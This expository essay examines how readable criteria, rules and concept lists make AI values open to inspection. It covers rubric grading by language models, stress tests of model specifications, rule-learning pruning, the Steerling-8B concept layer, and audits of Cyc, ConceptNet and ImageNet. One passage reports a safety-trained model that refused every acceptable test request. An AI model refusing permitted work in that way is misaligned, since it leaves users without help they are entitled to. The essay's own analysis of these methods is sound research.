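The best evidence that written criteria control the outcome comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted security weaknesses in 12 simulated company networks and had language models grade reports about them. The grader passed 96% of the correct reports when it used six hand-written checks, but only 4% when it used twelve checks written by a language model. The model-written checks included requirements that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. The grader rejected every flawed report with either set of checks. Switching between three graders changed these results by only a few points.

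The rule for combining the checks mattered almost as much. A report had to pass every check, so small error rates compounded. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, independently, only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of correct reports pass all ten, even though each check seems reasonable by itself. For another model-written list, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%.

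The graders agreed because most of the checks were about something concrete. When Asgari and colleagues replaced the checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 and required a 5 to pass, the three graders passed 13%, 56% and 79% of the correct reports. Even a yes-or-no check such as "Is the answer respectful?" probably requires the kind of judgment on which these graders differed.

Other results are less favourable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations, so a grader following them should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so in 17% of the cases involving one model and 32% of those involving another. Flaws in the reversed criteria may explain some of the failures, since a small language model wrote them, but the researchers checked a sample by hand. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that rewording or reordering a rubric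 without changing its meaning shifted the scores from some grading methods, and that converting the rubric into a fixed specification first made the scores more stable.

Graders can disagree about individual criteria and still produce the same overall ranking. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated an evaluation of three systems with a second grader and reached the same conclusions. This agreement is more reassuring to someone choosing between systems than to someone who wants to know what a criterion means.

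In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying the criteria makes graders agree more, using five graders from three companies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.58 for news summaries and 0.38 for medical criteria. A language model then rewrote the clauses on which the graders disagreed most. Alpha rose by 0.07 for the summaries, with no clear improvement on the other two datasets. The graders came no closer to the human experts on any of the three. The clarification apparently helped them settle on a shared reading that differed from the experts'.

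### Stress tests of model specifications

AI companies also write long documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave. They use these documents in training, often with language models as graders. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for situations that these documents don't settle. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice, and gave them to 12 models. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

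Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, all five broke the specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If answers that differ so much all violate the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The researchers found principles that conflict in this way. For example, one principle was to assume that users have good intentions, while others restricted risky information. A model asked for information with both dangerous and legitimate uses would break one principle by answering and another by refusing.

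In other cases the specification was too vague to separate good answers from mediocre ones. When a user in danger asked how to make a weapon for self-defence, all five models declined to explain how to build a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not, but the graders judged all the answers equally compliant.

The three graders also interpreted the specification differently. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. One grader found no false statements and passed the answer. Another decided that leaving out well-established theories violated the principle of factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, and the specification didn't say whether an omission can be inaccurate. The 9.7% figure also depends on the rule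 that an answer counts as a violation if at least two graders flagged it. If one had been enough, the figure would have been 49%.

Zhang and colleagues designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Companies have also released stronger models since. But even a better grader can't apply an instruction the document doesn't contain. *Mind the Gap* (2026), summarising this research, observes that annotators and training algorithms have to determine whatever the specification leaves open.

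### One value in different situations

Some of these gaps may be impossible to close in advance. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue that the situation can change what a value means, what it takes to achieve it, and how it ranks against other values. Some people would call the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" hate speech, and others a political opinion. Two people who agree that it is hateful may still disagree about whether free speech matters more. Someone who thinks fairness means helping the worst-off might want a bank to reduce false positives (approving loans that people can't repay) but a hospital to reduce false negatives (missing illnesses).

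They conclude that defining a value precisely before the situation arises is difficult and may be impossible. This seems right for broad terms such as "fair", but less so for narrow criteria. "Contains a short apology" means much the same in most conversations, and the situation mainly affects whether an apology is a good idea. Writing a new rubric for each prompt, or adjusting the weights to the prompt, partly answers the objection. But it leaves a reader less to inspect beforehand, since the criteria or weights may not exist until someone asks the question.

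### Changing one criterion at a time

Even with these problems, named criteria have a large practical advantage over a single preference score, because people can argue about one criterion and change it without collecting all their data again. Mu and colleagues describe annotators who preferred responses that gave suicidal users an American hotline number, which is useless in other countries. In a preference score, that habit would be mixed in with everything else the annotators liked. OpenAI's criteria state that the ideal answer does not include specific resources, so someone who thinks a suicidal person should always get a phone number can find that line and object to it.

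The alternative, training on human safety ratings, can be much harder. The team's first attempt produced a model that refused every acceptable request in the test set. The researchers eventually traced this to the ratings, which included too few acceptable requests with a refusal ranked low. They had to add such examples by hand and retrain the model.

Criteria can also help people find out which part of a standard is causing trouble. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks it failed, so if $F$ is the set of those checks, each one gets a share of

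$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F|} \quad \text{for } j \in F.$$

Adding up these shares over the correct reports shows which checks wrongly fail good work, and doing the same over the flawed reports shows which checks catch mistakes.

They used this method to examine what happens when developers ask a language model to improve a rubric. The model added requirements to one rubric, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, it deleted a check that the report mentioned every other real weakness, because it considered the check too vague. Before that, the rubric had caught every report that omitted a weakness the rubric's writers hadn't anticipated. Afterwards it caught between 8% and 25% of them. Across all the revisions, the model deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a mistake that no other check caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct report.

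Asgari and colleagues could prevent most of this damage by testing each proposed edit against 36 labelled reports and protecting the checks derived from human labels. They knew which reports were flawed because they had planted the flaws. To protect a criterion such as "judgmental" in the same way, someone would first have to decide which answers are judgmental.

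## What it costs to scale

Many of the systems described so far are small. MedEthEx covers 18 possible cases, and the learner behind the customer-service chatbot chose among 20 policies. Larger systems take longer to search for rules and to reason with them, need more labels and rules from people, and may be less accurate than an opaque model. Engineers have found ways to reduce each of these problems. Some of these methods have no effect on a system's values, while others exclude rules that people might have wanted or leave value judgments to another model.

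### Searching for rules

Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, give an example with eight relations about numbers and lists, such as odd(A) and succ(A,B), which means that B is the next number after A. Even with a limit of four literals and four variables per rule, the learner has 3,183,545 or more candidates to consider. One can reconstruct this figure. Three of the relations take one argument and five take two, so the number of possible conditions is

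$$3 \times 4 + 5 \times 4^2 = 92,$$

and there are $\binom{95}{4} = 3{,}183{,}545$ ways to choose four of them if repeats are allowed. A hypothesis can be any set of these rules, which makes $2^{3{,}183{,}545}$ hypotheses, a number with about 958,000 digits.

This gives builders a reason to keep the vocabulary short. By the same count, adding one two-place relation, such as `consents_to(person, action)`, would nearly double the number of rules, to 5,989,005. But if builders leave out a relation because it probably won't matter, and it turns out to matter, a learner can't make up for the missing feature, as the driving example showed.

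Cropper and colleagues' program, Shrinker, removes four kinds of pointless rule before the learner uses any examples. It finds them using only the background facts.

| Kind of rule | Example | Why it is pointless |
|---|---|---|
| It can never apply | `h ← odd(A), even(A)` | No number is both |
| One condition implies another | `h ← odd(A), int(A)` | Every odd number is an integer, so `int(A)` adds nothing |
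| It asks twice for something that has only one value | `h ← head(A,B), head(A,C)` | A list has only one first element, so B and C are the same |
| A condition is always true | `h ← len(A,B)` | Every list has a length |

Shrinker finds the first two kinds by generating combinations of up to three conditions and searching the background facts for a counterexample. For example, if none of the listed numbers is both odd and even, it forbids any rule that contains both conditions. Cropper and colleagues prove that this never removes an optimal hypothesis.

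Tests of Shrinker with Popper, the ILP system described earlier, covered 419 tasks, including drug design, films and the rules of games. With ten seconds of preprocessing, learning was faster on 178 tasks, by 20 minutes on average, and slower on 18, by about a second. In the detailed results, one game task went from 6.5 hours to 1 second and another from 10 hours to 33 seconds, which differs slightly from the reduction "from over 10 hours to only 2 seconds" reported in the abstract.

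*Efficient rule induction by ignoring pointless rules* also uses the negative examples. Its learner drops a condition if it excludes none of the negative examples that the rest of the rule covers. This made learning faster on 96 of 449 tasks, by 28 minutes on average. A third method, from *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025), removes many of the duplicate rules that differ only in their variable names. For example, the rule "there is a small blue piece" can use B for the piece and C for its size, or the other way round, and a learner may waste time testing both versions. On one task that allowed nine variables in a rule, removing duplicates cut the time spent generating hypotheses from over an hour to 17 seconds.

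Removing renamed copies can't affect a system's values, because at least one version of every rule remains. The other two methods guarantee only that the best rule for the supplied facts and examples remains. Suppose a residential home for adults and children wants to learn a rule for when staff may restrain someone. The positive examples are acceptable restraints, the negative examples are unacceptable ones, and all the examples involve adults. The condition `adult(X)` then excludes no negative example, so the learner drops it, and the resulting rule may allow staff to restrain a child. Popper would probably have dropped the condition without pruning, only later, because it chooses the shorter of two rules that fit equally well. Either program may drop a safeguard that matters only in cases nobody entered.

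Shrinker also treats every unlisted fact as false. If a hospital's records contain no patient who is both detained and competent to decide, Shrinker will forbid rules that mention the two conditions together. Cropper and colleagues point out that several tasks with the same background facts can share these constraints. This saves time, but the hospital would have to recompute them when it first admitted a detained patient who was competent to decide. Their proof covers only rules without "not", but many moral exceptions, such as the care-home rule about harm without consent, are easiest to write with it.

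Narrower templates speed up the search more crudely, by excluding rules regardless of their quality. ASPSynth, one of the systems compared in the pointless-rules paper, lists every possible rule before it starts, so the researchers had to limit rules to a size of four. On the drug-design tasks, its balanced accuracy was 57%, compared with 75% for Popper and 50% for guessing. The systems differ in other ways too, so the size limit may not explain the whole gap. But someone reading ASPSynth's rules could not tell from them whether the limit had excluded a better one.

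Builders can also divide a problem into parts. Borys and Stepanova split their block-building task into three because learning it all at once would have needed a broad vocabulary and loose templates, and Popper may fail to find any solution under those conditions. After the split, learning all the rules and planning the robot's moves took a few seconds. The parts of a tower are fairly obvious, but splitting an ethical problem can itself be a value judgment. If a builder has the system learn "harm" first, "consent" second and "impermissible" last, the builder assumes that people can judge whether something is harmful without asking whether the person affected agreed to it. Some people would disagree, for instance in the case of a tattoo or a boxing match.

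### Reasoning with probabilities

A neurosymbolic predictor has to add up the probabilities of every combination of symbols that leads to an answer. Each additional symbol doubles the number of combinations. The simplified driving task has only eight, but the full task, with 21 symbols, has 2,097,152.

In *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025) explain that many systems first build a logical formula describing which combinations lead to the answer, and that this formula can grow exponentially. Computing its exact probability is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and no known method is fast in every case.

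Their algorithm, DPNL, settles the symbols one at a time and stops as soon as the answer is certain, which avoids building the whole formula. In the earlier example, the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9, a pedestrian 0.2 and a green light 0.1. If there is a red light, the car must stop whatever else is in the image, which contributes 0.9 to the probability of stopping. If there is no red light but there is a pedestrian, the car must also stop, which adds $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. If there is neither, the car stops only when there is no green light, which adds $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.072$. The total is 0.992, as before, but DPNL considers only four cases instead of eight.

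Another option is to compile the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that many calculations then take time proportional to the circuit's size, although in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially with the formula's size. The paper rejects the common claim that neurosymbolic systems can't scale. For example, approximate training methods already work in protein design with several thousand interacting amino acids.

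Much recent work tries to make better use of hardware. *DPNL* (2026) lists four systems (KLAY, Lobster, Dolphin and DeepLog) that run part or all of the computation on graphics processors (GPUs). *XLOG* (2026) describes another, which gave the same exact probabilities as the established program ProbLog2 on five test programs, but its developers don't claim that it is faster at exact inference. *REASON* (2026) presents a specialised chip design that was 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and edge GPUs on six workloads and at least 310 times as energy-efficient. If each additional symbol doubles the work, though, a computer that is 50 times faster can handle only five more symbols in the same time.

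Large systems therefore often have to approximate. Scallop, which *XLOG* uses as a comparison, scores each conclusion from a limited number of proofs, or ways of deriving it from the rules. This limit can matter when different proofs represent different moral reasons. In the care-home monitor described earlier, either distress or damage triggers an alert. Suppose the network gives distress a probability of 0.3 and damage 0.6, and treats them as independent. The exact probability of an alert is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.72$, but a system that kept only the likelier proof would compute 0.6. If the alarm threshold were 0.7, that system would not alert anyone, and its explanation would mention only the damage. Distress is the more serious reason here, but an approximation that ranks proofs by probability can't take that into account.

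### Labels and background rules

The dataset of bird photographs needed about 1.3 million concept labels. Marconato and colleagues say that preventing reasoning shortcuts without a lot of labelling is an open problem. Writing rules by hand is also slow. Work on Cyc, a hand-written collection of everyday knowledge, began in 1984. Preparing the inputs can take many decisions too. Popper can't use raw continuous measurements, so someone has to divide ages, incomes or blood pressures into bands, and where they set the boundaries can determine whether a rule applies to a person.

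Language models can do much of this work cheaply. The largest example comes from Guide Labs, a company that wanted to train a language model with a layer of named concepts. It needed about 11 billion passages of text labeled from a list of more than 33,000 concepts. At ten seconds per passage, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 15,000 years.

The company's technical report of June 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how it automated the work:

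1. A language model from the company Mistral read 44 million passages and wrote about 500 million short tags, such as "climate change adaptation". About 14 million of them were distinct.
2. A clustering program sorted these tags into 80,000 groups. The Mistral model rated how coherent each group was, and the team discarded about 17,000.
3. The same model named the remaining groups. After merging near-duplicates, the team had about 33,600 concepts.
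4. A smaller model, trained on these results, labelled the full 11 billion passages.

The Mistral model was the smallest one tested that reliably followed the required format, which mattered because even a 1% failure rate would have spoiled nearly half a million annotations. Size and reliable formatting are sensible criteria for choosing a labelling model, but they have little to do with how well its labels capture what counts as manipulation or cruelty.

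Only part of Guide Labs' vocabulary came from clustering. The team also fixed separate lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. People therefore chose the names of the categories that bear most directly on values, but a language model set their boundaries by deciding which passages they applied to.

To check the labels, Guide Labs had a language model rate each one's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5. A score of 2 was enough to count as a success, because the team only required the concept to be "at least minimally present". People also rated samples of 50 passages and gave somewhat higher scores. Labels from the smaller model used in the final step averaged 2.94, down from 3.50 for the concepts assigned before it. A threshold this low helps find every passage that might involve a topic. But if one of the concepts were "consent",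 a passage that barely touched on it would count as a success.

The team also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. In the first part, nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They reported a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and an incoherent jumble in 17%. In the second part, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The language model's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people scored 3.50. This is good evidence that language models can name a group of words as well as people can. But the study didn't test whether people agree on when a concept applies. Two people can agree that "exploitation" is the right name for a group of words and still disagree about whether a particular employer is exploiting anyone.

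Language models can also supply a rule learner's predicates and facts. Borys and Stepanova discuss VisualPredicator, a robotics system whose predicates are short programs that query a vision-language model about an image, for example whether a jug is full. They warn that the answers can be unreliable for logically complex concepts, and recommend defining such concepts by rules over simpler predicates, so that the model only has to answer simple questions. This would help with values too. If a care home defined "neglect" through missed meals and unanswered calls, relatives could object to the definition, which they couldn't do if a model only labelled a resident as neglected.

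The background facts can also contain errors, and Cropper and colleagues describe handling these as an open challenge. With a program like Shrinker, a missing fact can be worse than a false one. If a language model summarised a hospital's records and omitted that a competent patient was detained, Shrinker might wrongly infer that competent patients cannot be detained. A false report of such a patient would act as a counterexample and keep rules about that combination available, though it could still mislead the learner later. Testing the learned rules on new cases may not reveal either mistake if the same language model wrote the facts for those cases. Someone would have to compare a sample of the facts with the original records.

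### Accuracy on different kinds of data

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate on structured data with meaningful features. The comparisons described so far are consistent with this. Readable models did as well as opaque ones on criminal records, which already consist of named features, and on knee X-rays, where radiologists had agreed on the features that matter. They did somewhat worse on bird photographs. On the drawings of fictional robots, the readable model was about 10 percentage points less accurate than the black box when its concept list omitted four of the ten foot shapes, but the gap was less than 4 points when the list was complete. A loss of accuracy may therefore mean that a concept is missing, and builders should check for this before concluding that readable models don't work on their data.

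Sometimes the builders want to lose some accuracy. In the earlier hiring example, a model that considers only experience can match at most 75 of the managers' 100 decisions, while an opaque model could match all 100 by learning to reject people who had taken a career break. A company that wants to stop penalising career breaks should be happy to give up those 25 percentage points, and the people deciding whether to use the model need to know where the extra accuracy comes from.

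### A language model with named concepts

Ordinary text is harder because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. Most earlier concept lists for language were narrow, such as the ones researchers had ChatGPT write for sorting reviews and news articles. Guide Labs announced *Steerling-8B* (2026), a general language model with 8 billion parameters (learned numbers) that explains its output partly through the labels described above.

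A language model computes a score for every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. It usually does this by multiplying an internal vector $h$ by a set of weights $W_y$ for each token $y$. Steerling splits $h$ into three parts, so the score becomes

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, combines the named concepts. The second, $\hat{u}$, combines about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own. The third, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder. The three contributions add up exactly to the score, so this part of the explanation involves no approximation.

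The concept layer requires little extra computing power. It makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer, using a wide range of computing power, and found that the penalty for including it didn't grow as computing power increased. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It beat LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, but both date from 2023, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Guide Labs projects that the layer would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a model of that scale, but nobody has yet built one with the layer.

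Some of Steerling's early weaknesses were unrelated to its readability. After the main stage of training, it scored only 30% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Guide Labs traced this to a training schedule that hid too much of the text. A short additional run that hid less of the text and used a different mix of data raised the score to 42%.

It is less clear how much of Steerling's behaviour the named concepts explain. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contribution to its predictions. The formula is

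$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|},$$

averaged over many predictions. The top line includes the discovered concepts, which have no human-written or machine-written names when training ends. Suppose that for some token the named concepts contribute 1, the discovered concepts 7 and the remainder 1.5. The result is 84%, but the named concepts supply only about 11% of the total. The published figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of the named concepts. Leaving out the remainder during training would raise the figure to 100% automatically. Guide Labs tried this in a smaller model, but its abilities suffered too much.

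In the last stage of training, Guide Labs limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts. This shortens the explanations, though up to four fifths of the concepts in an explanation may still be unnamed.

The names also have to be accurate. A language model compared each concept's name with the tokens that the concept makes more likely, and rated the match 3.77 out of 5 on average. Steerling also detects the named concepts very well in new text, but that test treats the automated labels as the correct answers, so a high score partly shows that one model has learned to reproduce another's judgments.

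Leakage is a risk here too. Guide Labs acknowledges that training a model to predict text can push extra information into its concept scores. To limit this, it replaced the model's own scores with the labels in a share of the training steps. It reduced that share to zero during the final stage so that the model would learn to work without labels, as it must in use. This is reasonable, but it removes one of the protections against leakage while the model is still learning.

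A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B* (2026), raises the concern that training the concept scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This seems wrong as a claim about the arithmetic, because the scores feed directly into the output. The more serious possibility is that a score affects the output without measuring the concept it is named after.

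One way to test this is to turn up a concept and see whether the text changes to match. Guide Labs did so with 72 randomly chosen concepts before the final stage of training, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Turning up the concept inside the model | 1.07 | 0.97 |

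Turning up a concept brought it into the text slightly more often than asking for it, but the writing was much worse. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs pushed them. To address these problems, it added four short training phases to teach the model to respond to such changes.

Guide Labs hopes that adjusting concepts can replace "thousands of safety training examples". If this works, anyone inspecting the model's values would have a list of concepts and settings, which is much easier to read and dispute than thousands of examples. But the list would describe only what the company intended. To find out whether a setting such as "less manipulation" works, someone would still have to read the model's outputs and judge which are manipulative.

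## Audits of knowledge bases and category lists

Builders often take facts and categories for their systems from general-purpose collections that other people compiled years earlier, and they inherit any value judgments those people made. Most of these collections consist of short, readable entries, so anyone with access could check them one at a time, and a few researchers have tried.

### Whose common sense Cyc records

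Cyc is probably the most ambitious of the hand-written collections. When the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, expert systems (programs that apply a human specialist's rules) failed badly outside their own subject. Sherron (2000), in *Constructing Common Sense*, repeats the example of a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles from a description of a rusty old car. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd proposed to fix this with a large base of everyday facts and rules, which would also make it easier to add new knowledge.

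According to *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022), Cyc's staff read encyclopedia entries and newspaper articles and entered both the facts stated there and whatever the writer had assumed readers already knew. The second task depends heavily on each employee's judgment. From an invented sentence such as "The nurse hurried home to feed her children", one employee might enter that parents feed their children, and another that nurses are women.

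Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), estimates that Cyc reached about 30 million entries, which cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually learn by reading on its own, but Liu writes that this never happened. That is about $7 and eight minutes of work per entry. Reading every entry once to check it, at ten seconds each, would take about 42 person-years, or 2% of the work that went into building the knowledge base.

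Adam (1998), in *Artificial Knowing*, asked whose common sense Cyc represented. Lenat's answer was, in effect, that it was everyone's, including professors, waitresses and small children. Adam replied that these people would disagree about what is obvious, even within one culture. In a passage that Sherron quotes, Adam describes Cyc's models as "unconsciously reflecting the views of those in powerful, privileged positions".

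One of Adam's examples is a rule that drivers in America are unlikely to get a speeding ticket if they are less than 5 miles per hour over the limit. The rule ignores the driver's race, gender and age, and someone whom the police stop more often than others might well call it false. Adam also criticised Cyc's contexts, separate compartments that can hold conflicting views. According to Provo, Adam suggested that Cyc might have contexts for capitalism and Marxism but none for a feminist economics that counts women's unpaid work.

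These examples are good evidence that Cyc's builders were choosing among views while describing the result as consensus, but they don't show how many entries have this problem. Outsiders can't easily find out, even though the entries are readable in form, because few people have access to them. Cycorp, the private company that owns Cyc, released two partial versions and later discontinued both. In 2022 it was still hiring people to write entries.

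Sherron partly defends the project, arguing that Cyc could include the common sense of several groups because its contexts can contradict one another. If each context were labeled with its author's background, users could trace a conclusion back to the people who believed its premises. This proposal is sensible and would take little work. But Sherron acknowledges that Cyc did not yet include multiple perspectives, and labels can't make up for views that nobody entered.

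### Counting prejudice in ConceptNet

Anyone can inspect ConceptNet, so researchers could count its entries. Each entry links two terms, as in (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest), and much of the content came from web users who typed in common-sense statements. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptNet as the most widely used resource of its kind and audits it together with GenericsKB, a collection of general statements gathered from websites.

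They started with 329 words for groups of people, sorted by origin, gender, religion and profession. They collected every ConceptNet entry containing one of these words, more than 100,000, and about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB. Two programs labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral. One measured sentiment, the general tone of the wording, and the other measured regard, the attitude towards the group. The researchers hid the group's name from both programs so that the programs' own biases wouldn't affect the labels.

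If $S_t$ is the set of statements about group $t$, and $S_t^-$ the negative ones, the group's score for prejudice is

$$O^-(t) = 100 \times \frac{|S_t^-|}{|S_t|}.$$

A matching score, $O^+(t)$, measures favouritism. Mehrabi and colleagues count praise as a harm too, because a statement such as "British people are brilliant" generalises about a whole group.

In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative in sentiment and 3.4% in regard, roughly 4,000 entries by either measure. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%. These totals combine praise and criticism. Some groups fared much worse than average, with the share of statements showing negative regard reaching 17% for one group in ConceptNet and 100% for one in GenericsKB.

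The counts are rough. Crowdworkers labelled more than 4,500 of the statements by hand, and their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 for ConceptNet and 0.50 for GenericsKB (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the ConceptNet sample, the workers agreed with only 34% of the regard program's "prejudiced" labels. The sentiment program wrongly marked fewer statements as prejudiced but missed 74% of those that the workers considered prejudiced.

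Hiding the group's name also hides some kinds of prejudice. If ConceptNet contained the entry "a woman is used for cooking", the programs would process only the statement that something is used for cooking, which sounds neutral. The audit also treats the many positive statements about teachers as extreme favouritism, which some people will find odd to call a harm. It assumes that an ideal collection would contain no positive or negative statements about any group. That standard can be defended, but the auditors supplied it rather than finding it in the entries.

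### Deleting entries and retraining a network

Mehrabi and colleagues also audited COMeT, a language model trained on ConceptNet to write new entries in the same format. They had it complete ten entries for every pairing of a group with one of 34 relations, about 112,000 in all. Its output included the claims that Mexicans cause poverty and that Muslims cause terrorism. About 22% of its statements were positive or negative by the regard measure, compared with 3.4% of ConceptNet's. The comparison is not quite fair, because COMeT had to complete every relation for every group, including relations that invite a judgment, while ConceptNet's contributors could choose what to write about.

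The researchers then removed from the training data every entry that either program had labelled positive or negative, and retrained COMeT. People rated samples from both versions.

| Share of COMeT's statements | Original | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

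The filter had little effect on the first two measures but changed the third by nearly 5 percentage points, and the share of valid statements fell by 6 points. The effect was probably small because COMeT had learned from a lot of other text before it was trained on ConceptNet, though the experiment didn't test this. The drop in valid statements may have come from deleting true statements that contain emotive words, such as that surgeons treat injuries.

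This is the study's clearest evidence in favor of readable knowledge. Anyone who accepts the auditors' standard can delete the offending entries from a copy of ConceptNet, and a program that only looks up entries in that copy will never use them. COMeT has no entry about Mexicans and poverty to delete, so the researchers could only change its training data and hope that its output improved.

### The people in ImageNet

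ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photographs sorted into 21,841 categories, which its builders took from WordNet, a database of English words. It supported much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Its categories include 2,832 kinds of person. In 2009 the builders removed any category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but insults without a warning stayed in. The filter worked like the rule discussed earlier that permits anything nobody has called impermissible.

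Ten years later, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, checked all 2,832 categories. The team included two of ImageNet's creators, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, so it was unusually well placed to act on its findings. Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged a category as unsafe if it was offensive in itself, like a racial slur, or if applying it to someone could cause offence, like a religion or a sexual orientation. They flagged 1,593 categories, more than half.

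The team also asked crowdworkers to rate how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 5. They added this second test because a photograph can't show, for example, whether someone is a philanthropist. Searching the web for such a category returns the most distinctive pictures, which are often stereotypes, such as people in traditional costume for "Bahamian". The team recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4.

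| Person categories | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| **Total** | **2,832** | **1,177,284** |

By this standard, only about one category in 18 was fit for use, although the list had been public for a decade. Yang and colleagues planned to remove the unsafe categories from ImageNet, mark the ones that are hard to picture, and let visitors to the website report others. Deleting a category doesn't affect networks that have already learned from its images, and engineers had been reusing such networks for years. But most research uses a subset of 1,000 categories, which is still a standard test for image networks and includes only three kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

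The standard of harm is again the auditors' own, and some of its results are hard to reconcile. The students flagged "theist" but not "irreligionist", and "orphan" but not "policyholder" or "vegetarian". The second test also measured something slightly different from what the team wanted. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people can easily picture their own daughters, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is somebody's daughter. Yang and colleagues point this out, and they describe offensiveness as subjective and constantly evolving, which would mean that no audit of this kind can be final.

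Still, the team published the list of flagged categories by number, so readers can look up each decision, and someone who thinks "orphan" is harmless can argue for putting it back. They could not point to anything so specific in a network trained on the images.

An audit like this requires a list short enough for people to review in full. Guide Labs' machine-written list of concepts is nearly 12 times as long as ImageNet's list of person categories. The company checked whether its concepts were coherent and, for 0.3% of them, whether people could recognise them, but not whether they were insulting or unfair. Most slurs would pass both checks. The study that found opinions among machine-written bird concepts collected examples but did not estimate how common such opinions were.

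### Missing entries

All these audits start from what is in the collection. An entry can be true and inoffensive and still lead to a bad conclusion because another entry is missing. Provo gives the example of MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infections, which once suggested a prior amniocentesis (a test during pregnancy) in the case of a male patient. Its rules about amniocentesis may all have been correct, but it lacked the fact that men don't become pregnant. Someone reading the rules one by one would probably not have noticed the omission.

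A group can get a good prejudice score in ConceptNet because it has few entries. A group with a single neutral entry scores 0, the best possible result. For a group with no entries, the formula divides zero by zero. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore also counted the entries for each group and found between none and several thousand. The average was roughly 310, with a variance of 141,538, or a standard deviation of about 376 entries.

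That count could reveal gaps only because the researchers brought their own list of groups. They took most of it from an earlier dataset for measuring stereotypes and added the missing groups they noticed, including Armenians. They acknowledge that their list still omits some groups, such as non-binary people. If a group is missing from both ConceptNet and the researchers' list, the audit doesn't detect the gap.

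A category can also pass inspection when its images are unbalanced. "Mother" passed both ImageNet tests, but its images mostly show women holding children. A network that learns from them may fail to recognise a mother at work, and this problem can't be seen from the category's name. To look for imbalances, Yang and colleagues had people label the images by apparent gender, skin colour and age. They chose these three because they considered them the only characteristics protected by US anti-discrimination law that are visible in a photograph. This check could show that a category contains too few older people, but not that it leaves out people with disabilities.

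### An assumption that experts confirmed

Expert reviewers miss some mistakes because they share them. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the builders of expert systems at work in the 1980s and 1990s. The builders saw a purely technical problem when their programs failed outside a narrow subject, or fell "off the knowledge cliff", as they put it. Forsythe argued that the builders' unstated assumptions were partly responsible.

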